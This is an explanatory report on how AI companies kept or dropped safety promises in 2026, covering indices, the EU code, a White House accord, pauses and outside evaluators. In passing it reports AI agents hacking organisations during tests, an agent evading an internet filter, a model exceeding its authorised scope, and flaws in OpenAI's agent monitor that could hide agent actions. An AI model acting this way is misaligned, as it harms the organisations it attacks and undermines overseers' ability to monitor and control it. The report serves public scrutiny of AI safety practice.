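| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D− | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D− |
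| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D− |

The scores use the American grading scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a C+ 2.3 and a D− 0.7. Letter grades can therefore make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but missed a C+ by only 0.02. xAI missed a D− by 0.05.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves. Reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute does not publish their individual grades. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and Russell, one of the reviewers, signed both. A less worried panel might have given every company higher grades. But the index's top three companies also lead Wang and colleagues' scores, even though the methods are very different. Both methods favour companies that publish a lot, so they may share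 a bias.

The index also tracks the Seoul signatories' progress since 2025. About 16 months after the deadline for publishing a safety framework, its reviewers advised Mistral to publish a full one and noted that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had none.

A more serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had published frameworks, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain limits. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Russell said companies were planning to release systems even if doing so was "demonstrably unsafe".

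These changes seem to contradict the strongest promise made at Seoul, because a company cannot both refuse to deploy a model with intolerable risks and reserve the right to deploy it if a rival does. But the companies set their own thresholds, and they also wrote, in the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, that their approaches "may evolve" if they explained the changes publicly. A company could therefore argue that it had updated its approach as the signatories had agreed. It would be easier to establish a breach if a company released a model above its own threshold without sufficient safeguards, but outsiders often lack the evidence to tell whether this has happened.

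### What difference law makes to the EU code

The EU code addresses several weaknesses of the voluntary commitments. The Commission has the power to investigate companies, so the AI Office does not have to rely, as Wang and colleagues did, on what companies choose to publish. The code also requires a company to give the AI Office its safety report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market, or within 15 working days after that if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

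Under these rules, a case like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would depend on whether an experimental release counts as placing a model on the market. The AI Act's definition covers models that a company supplies in the course of business, even free of charge, so Google would have had difficulty arguing that its release did not count. More importantly, an official could have decided the question. The public might still have had to wait, because the code requires companies to send the full report to the AI Office but does not require them to publish more than a summary.

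A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does. The other three undertakings place no obligations on companies that do not sign them. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, signed the 2023 commitments but not the 2026 accord.

There is some evidence that the prospect of binding rules changed what companies did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines drew near. The timing doesn't prove that the law was the cause, since the companies' models had also become more dangerous. The rules may also have made the frameworks longer more than they made them precise, since the new versions still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

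Mistral signed the code, yet came last in the index. The reviewers relied heavily on public material, so they could have missed documents that Mistral had sent to the AI Office. But a company can also sign a code and do little until somebody enforces it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, and four months is too short to show whether it will fine a large developer or order one to withdraw a model.

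Vague commitments are also hard to enforce even when they are legally binding. Stelling and colleagues point out that in California it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. If a company has written that it "may consider" a pause, a court would struggle to find that it broke its commitment by continuing. The EU code is stronger because it specifies what a framework must contain instead of leaving that to each company. Companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they have to justify that decision to the AI Office.

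### What has happened under the 2026 accord

The accord improves on the 2023 promises in some ways. Outside audits and an independent board committee would fill two of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' frameworks. The signatories also went beyond testing finished products by promising controls during training. This matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

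The accord's main weakness is the audit. It does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could keep its promise even if it hired an auditor that depends on it for income, gave that auditor a narrow task and kept the results private. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells audits of AI systems, sees a "giant loophole" here. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules on who may audit AI systems, but financial auditors have to meet such rules to guard against the same problem.

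The government took the main official steps in the weeks after the signing. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition of the term within 60 days. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, as the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. None of these measures requires companies to carry out any of the four layers.

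The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Those standards could eventually specify what the accord does not, such as which tests an auditor must run and what a company must do if it fails one. Until the companies agree on them, outsiders have little to check. The accord sets no deadline for hiring an auditor, so a signatory that has not hired one by December 2026 hasn't broken it.

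The administration seems content with this arrangement. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring regard the accord as a move in the opposite direction, toward companies policing themselves.

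The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. By 30 November two of them, Amodei and Brockman, were asking for more than the accord contains.

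## What did single companies promise, and what did they do?

AI companies have kept their individual safety promises about as unevenly as their joint ones. By several accounts, OpenAI never gave a safety team the computing power it promised in 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Since July 2026, however, both companies have held back training or releases, even though this put them at some disadvantage. Both have also let in outside evaluators, although OpenAI has done so on narrower terms than Altman promised.

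### OpenAI's 20% for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over those four years.

People often remember this as a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, for example, describes it as 20% of the company's total. The difference matters because OpenAI kept buying chips. If it had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 400 a year later, a fifth of the original stock would be 20 units, or 5% of the new total. The promise also didn't specify how much the team should get in any one year, so OpenAI could have given it very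 little at first and still claimed to be on schedule.

According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the team reported its first results that December in a paper on a method that might let people supervise superintelligent machines. In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers who had worked on the team, for allegedly leaking information. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May, and OpenAI closed the team the same week, ten months into the four years.

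Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that the team never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research. Accused of rushing products to market, Altman and Brockman wrote that safety might delay releases and that this was "ok". In August 2024 Altman described the original promise differently, as giving at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. That version is easier to keep, because a company can count the filters and tests its products need anyway toward the 20%.

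A shortage of chips may not be the only reason the team ended. Sutskever had helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. In Observer's *Inside OpenAI's 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024), Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, described friction between camps at OpenAI. She thought people who did not share Altman's vision had left, by choice or under pressure. She also doubted the other members of the company's new safety committee would have an equal voice while Altman led it. Altman left the committee in September 2024.

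Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept the promise, because the company did not publish how much computing power the team used. The public heard of a shortfall only from people who had left the company or who spoke anonymously. Keeping the promise would have meant setting aside chips for years that OpenAI could otherwise have used to train or run products. No incident or law had pushed the company to make the promise.

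### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the safety levels into which the policy sorted models. A level 2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but no more reliably or fully than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. If Anthropic could not introduce the level 3 safeguards at once, it had to take a temporary measure, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

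In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. He delayed the release for almost a week of tests, and the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic was then closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion, and Amodei called the decision painful. The episode shows that Anthropic would delay a release by about a week when it had reason to hurry, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would have stopped training for months.

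Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to the news site Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. With such a lead, it would delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost the lead. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

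This argument has some merit, because a pause at Anthropic would not make anyone else's models safer. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is too little to count as a significant lead, the promise to delay would hardly ever apply.

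Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it fell due, which is different from breaking it, and anyone could see the change by comparing the policy's two versions. The company also offered more disclosure, through roadmaps for its safety work and regular risk reports. METR has reviewed parts of the reports for February and August 2026. Outsiders can therefore see more of Anthropic's reasoning than under the old policy, though the new one commits the company to less.

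Promises that appear only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may also be legally unenforceable. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law, and thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document for that purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

OpenAI had loosened its own rules ten months earlier. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, and must tell the public. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the head of its preparedness team had moved to another job at the company a few weeks before the new version came out, the team's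 second change of leader in under a year. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing it.

### The embedded evaluators

Before September 2026, companies largely set the terms of outside testing. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

That summer, OpenAI tried giving outside evaluators closer access. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents, working under escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad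 summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the cuts. The company said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

On 12 September Amodei promised to give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Altman promised to do the same. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

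Accenture's independence is doubtful because Anthropic pays it directly. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) raises this objection in its headline, and Anthropic agreed that pooled or government money would be better in the long term. The two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies, a standard Accenture does not appear to meet.

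On 15 October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an AI evaluator, company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company may ask them to remove a few kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, though Sacks has questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

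Six people can examine only part of what a frontier company does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, and Krell replied that those banks get whole teams. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in the three weeks after METR staff began working inside the company. METR had reviewed earlier reports in the same way, so the two reviews are weak evidence of what the new access adds.

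Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and added, "talking to METR was my job". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports OpenAI's reply that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers also worried OpenAI would retreat from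 its promise on evaluators, which the company denied.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table compares the agreements' terms, as described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six people, with tools comparable to those of internal risk teams | No approval needed; limited redactions |
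| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | – |
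| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and results, for six weeks | Nothing public about models used only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Training runs, through the model's internal workings | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings public |

These are useful projects by capable groups, but they fall short of what Altman promised. The evaluators have only temporary access, cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and are limited in whom they can talk to. None of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however,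 say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

All three dismissed researchers called the agreements a retreat from the September promise. OpenAI describes them as a first phase and as part of its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed in principle on a second project, with broader access, in early 2027, so the arrangement could still become what Altman described. thezvi thinks Anthropic has not delivered full employee-like access either.

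The companies have a reason for caution. An evaluator with an employee's access could take trade secrets to a rival, or thieves could steal them through the evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, where that work did not meet stricter controls. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. It began to release Astra six days after restarting that run.

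On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Within days it said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer when OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

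OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about it.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and only OpenAI could judge when that was. On 30 November the company wrote that the pause had hurt its competitive position, but Business Standard's account gives no figure for the harm and no date on which work resumed. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how long the September pause lasted, though the August pause has a known end.

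An earlier promise also influenced events in August. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches the Critical risk level. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. The September pause followed more directly from an incident.

These are the main delays that companies announced, or journalists reported, in the second half of 2026:

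| Month | Company | What it held back | For how long | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
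| September | Meta | A Muse model | – | A Muse model had broken into another company during a test |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in its safeguards | An agent had evaded an internet filter |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Beyond its planned October release | The model had exceeded its authority in tests |
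| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data, before developers train it to be useful and safe. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company has used the time to move staff to safety work, set up restricted computing clusters that make its model weights harder to steal, and fix more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress.

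Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the decision was proactive and did not follow a security incident or a credible concern about one. That sets it apart from most of the year's pauses. But Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations earlier in the year, and in September Amodei had called on the whole industry, including his own company, to slow down, so starting to train the next model on schedule would have been awkward for him.

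Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because his American rivals are so close. He estimated that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Anthropic also had new shareholders to consider, having gone public on 19 November in an offering that raised $81 billion. Its shares rose by more than 10% on the day the delay was announced, after falling the week before, according to The Business Times. Many things move a share price, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

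According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report on Scripps News, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". The company had updated Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, in recent months, so it still had up-to-date products to sell.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. The rule does not restrict other uses, including safety work. Anthropic itself decides which models and uses the rule covers.

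Amodei described the two-week wait as an experiment. He wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. He could argue that a longer wait would hurt Anthropic more if its rivals did not have to wait too, but two weeks leaves little time to find a problem that shows up only after long use.

Outsiders normally cannot see when a company starts a training run, but METR's six people at Anthropic may be able to, and they can publish what they find. If they can see this, the January date would be easier to verify than anything OpenAI has announced about its pauses.

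In the same essay, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". The company had removed its written conditions for a pause nine months earlier. This sentence does not replace them, because it contains no threshold and leaves the judgment entirely to Anthropic.

### Google and Meta

Google has kept up a faster pace. On 18 September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. The disclosure followed a Wall Street Journal inquiry, according to KTVU. On 29 September Google signed the White House accord, and the next day it announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had become public only two days before.

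Hassabis had agreed that a slower pace was needed, but that was an aim, so Google broke no promise by going ahead. Limiting who can use a new model is also a kind of safeguard. Still, Anthropic said it dropped the pause pledge because a company that holds back a model can expect a rival to release one, and the timing illustrates that problem.

The delayed model Zuckerberg mentioned in September was a version of Muse. One of Meta's Muse models had reached the internet and hacked another company while Irregular, a security startup, was testing it. Meta blamed a misconfiguration. Zuckerberg would be right that the industry need not slow down together if every company delayed its own dangerous models for long enough, but Meta alone judged how dangerous the delayed model was and when it had done enough to fix it.

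### What the kept promises have in common

| Promise or decision | Outcome by 4 December 2026 | Cost to the company | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for superalignment | By several accounts, OpenAI did not deliver it, and it closed the team | A fifth of its 2023 stock, over four years | Only OpenAI |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic withdrew it | Possibly months of lost ground | Anyone could check the wording, but only Anthropic the safeguards |
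| Anthropic and OpenAI: embedded evaluators | Anthropic largely delivered; OpenAI began narrower projects | At least $1 billion over five years for Anthropic, and some risk of leaks at both | The evaluators |
| OpenAI: pauses and a shelved release | OpenAI carried them out, by its own account | A competitive cost it did not quantify | Anyone could see the missing release, but only OpenAI the pauses |
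| Anthropic: delayed pretraining and 14-day wait | The delay is under way | At least six weeks | Possibly METR |

Companies did best on promises that required limited time or resources and came due quickly, such as a week of tests, two weeks without training or six desks for METR. The two promises that failed were open-ended and became harder to keep as chips grew more valuable and competition increased. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments fit this pattern, since companies did well on promises that required little of them.

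Giving someone outside the company a stake in a promise also seems to help. METR knew what access it had asked OpenAI for, so the public could learn within days how far the agreement fell short. The superalignment team had no such outside party, and the public heard its complaints only when its leaders quit.

But much of the difference may come from how old the promises are. The superalignment promise failed within ten months, and Anthropic's pause pledge lasted 29 months. By 4 December, the promise of embedded evaluators was twelve weeks old, and Anthropic had announced its delay four days earlier. Twelve weeks after OpenAI promised its 20%, outsiders had no particular reason to doubt that promise either.

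The sample has other faults. All five cases come from two companies, and several share a cause, the Hugging Face incident. Altman made his promise on evaluators in reply to Amodei's, so the two are hardly independent. The cases are well known partly because they were dramatic, and companies may keep or break many less dramatic promises without anyone writing about it. OpenAI announced its pauses as it made them, so they were more decisions than promises.

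Five cases are too few to establish a rule about which promises companies keep, but they are enough to refute some sweeping claims. OpenAI shelved a finished model while competing with other companies, so AI companies do sometimes give up a commercial advantage for safety. Anthropic withdrew its best-known pledge before the pledge had ever required a pause, which shows that a written promise may not last until it is needed.

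## Why do company leaders warn about their own products?

Company leaders probably warn about AI for several reasons. Some of them wrote about the danger years before they had anything to sell, which is good evidence that they believed in it. Commercial interest better explains which laws they support than why they warn, and pressure from staff helps explain why the warnings grew louder in September 2026.

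Critics and supporters have offered six main explanations, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Warnings from before the company had a product, and costly choices that follow from them |
| Burdening smaller rivals | Support for rules with high fixed costs, and little interest in rules that bind only the largest companies |
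| Publicity | Warnings timed for launches and share sales, and encouragement for staff to repeat them |
| Recruiting and staff pressure | Stronger warnings after employees protest or resign |
| Protection against blame | General warnings on the record, little change in conduct, and requests for legal protection |
| Holding back China | Limits that fall harder on Chinese companies than on American ones |

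### What the founders wrote before they had products

Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic and expects others to build it anyway may decide to build it more carefully and warn everyone else. Several founders described the danger early. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei points out that he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

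Private messages are better evidence than blog posts because their writers did not expect the public to read them. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed many such messages. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He added that their project would "aggressively support all regulation".

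The same court records show that ambition and money were motives from the start, alongside fear of AI. Altman was trying to win Musk's backing, so his concern for safety was also part of a pitch. In a September 2017 email, Sutskever asked Altman whether building highly capable AI was truly his primary motivation, and how it related to his political goals. In a diary entry from that year, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. None of these documents can show how much weight each person gives to safety today.

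### Do the rules burden smaller rivals?

Sacks, the technology investor who was Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has accused Amodei of regulatory capture since at least October 2025. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe regulatory capture as an industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare before public welfare. Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's essay of 30 November. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him as writing, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thought the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

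This makes economic sense. A $10 million audit would take half the yearly revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales. Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the largest companies also have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification.

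Whether a law burdens start-ups depends on which companies it applies to. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which reserves its strictest duties for companies with high revenue. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would have had little reason to support it. Amodei says the rules Anthropic favours apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies.

HotAir, a conservative American site, disputes this in a hostile column. It reports that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers models trained with 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York and about 1% of what today's frontier models take. If the figure is right, the draft would reach well beyond the leading companies. How far would depend on whether it exempts companies with low revenue, as California does.

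Capture can also work in the opposite direction from the one Sacks describes. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that companies would use their influence to prevent regulation, weaken it or make it favour some goals over others. A company could do this by publicly asking for a law while privately working to weaken it.

David Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead might welcome one even if its smaller rivals faced no extra paperwork. Zuckerberg's position fits this explanation, since his company was behind and he saw no need for a slowdown. But Musk, who was also behind, agreed with Amodei. The pattern was reversed in 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead and Altman did not sign the pause letter.

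### Why not simply stop?

If company leaders are worried, they could slow down without a law. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the staff letter of July 2026 by writing, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks raised much the same point in September.

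A sincere company can answer that it faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by acting selfishly, though all would be better off if nobody did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a company gets one more point by racing, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3. A law that makes both slow down would leave both better off, so a company can sincerely want the law and still refuse to slow down alone.

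This only partly answers Sinofsky. The dilemma explains why a company would not stop for long by itself, but the company could still take smaller steps without falling far behind its competitors. A company seeking regulatory capture would also ask for a law, so the request alone doesn't show which motive a company has. How companies respond to specific bills is better evidence of their motives.

### Lobbying and campaign money

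OpenAI's lobbying has often conflicted with its leaders' statements. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. The next month, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act. In a 2022 paper, the company had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked for changes, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
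| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 (rejected by the Senate) | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times |
| California's SB 53, 2025 (passed) | Wanted compliance with federal or EU arrangements to count instead | Endorsed it |
| Congressional elections, 2026 | Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws | Gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards |

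SB 1047 would have required safety tests and a shutdown mechanism for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Few start-ups could have afforded to train such a model, so OpenAI's opposition looks more like an ordinary wish to avoid regulation than an attempt to burden small rivals. OpenAI could reasonably reply that one federal law is better than fifty state laws, but no such federal law was close to passing.

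Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Fifteen months after the group started, Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind after the incidents of 2026, or he may see no contradiction, because the proposal gives governments no specific role.

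Anthropic's record matches its statements more closely. It has backed state transparency bills while calling for a federal standard, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026). But Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, which mostly required things it already did. It would give up much more under the waiting period that Amodei now wants in law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) finds it unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

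### Publicity and the flotation

A warning can also advertise a product, because a model that sounds powerful enough to be dangerous also sounds capable of useful work. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, citing the risk of misuse, and received far more press coverage than a routine release would have brought. It released the full model that November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

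Amodei had an obvious reason to want attention in September 2026. His essay appeared about ten weeks before Anthropic went public at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. He and his six co-founders owned about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at that price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares. Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion, so the founders kept almost 99% of their stakes.

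These stakes give the founders a strong interest in Anthropic's success and make a real slowdown expensive for them. If a slowdown reduced the share price by 1%, they would together lose about $1.5 billion on paper. Amodei says all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, they have less to gain personally, though they may still want the money for causes they care about.

The timing of Amodei's warnings only loosely fits the idea that they were publicity. They began long before the flotation and continued after it. He announced the delay to Anthropic's next model on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. According to ANI's *Anthropic Shares Surge on Nasdaq Debut Reaching 1.44 Trillion Cap*, he had told investors on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its AI systems were safe. This weakens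 the objection a cynic could make, that he announced the delay only after investors had paid.

The warnings have worked badly as advertising to the public. thezvi cites a national poll in which nearly 80% of Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. That matters less if the warnings are aimed at investors or business customers, who may care more about what a model can do.

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, suggests another commercial reason, that a safety pause could hide a plateau in performance. Events have not supported the idea. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power.

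### Staff who leave and staff who keep quiet

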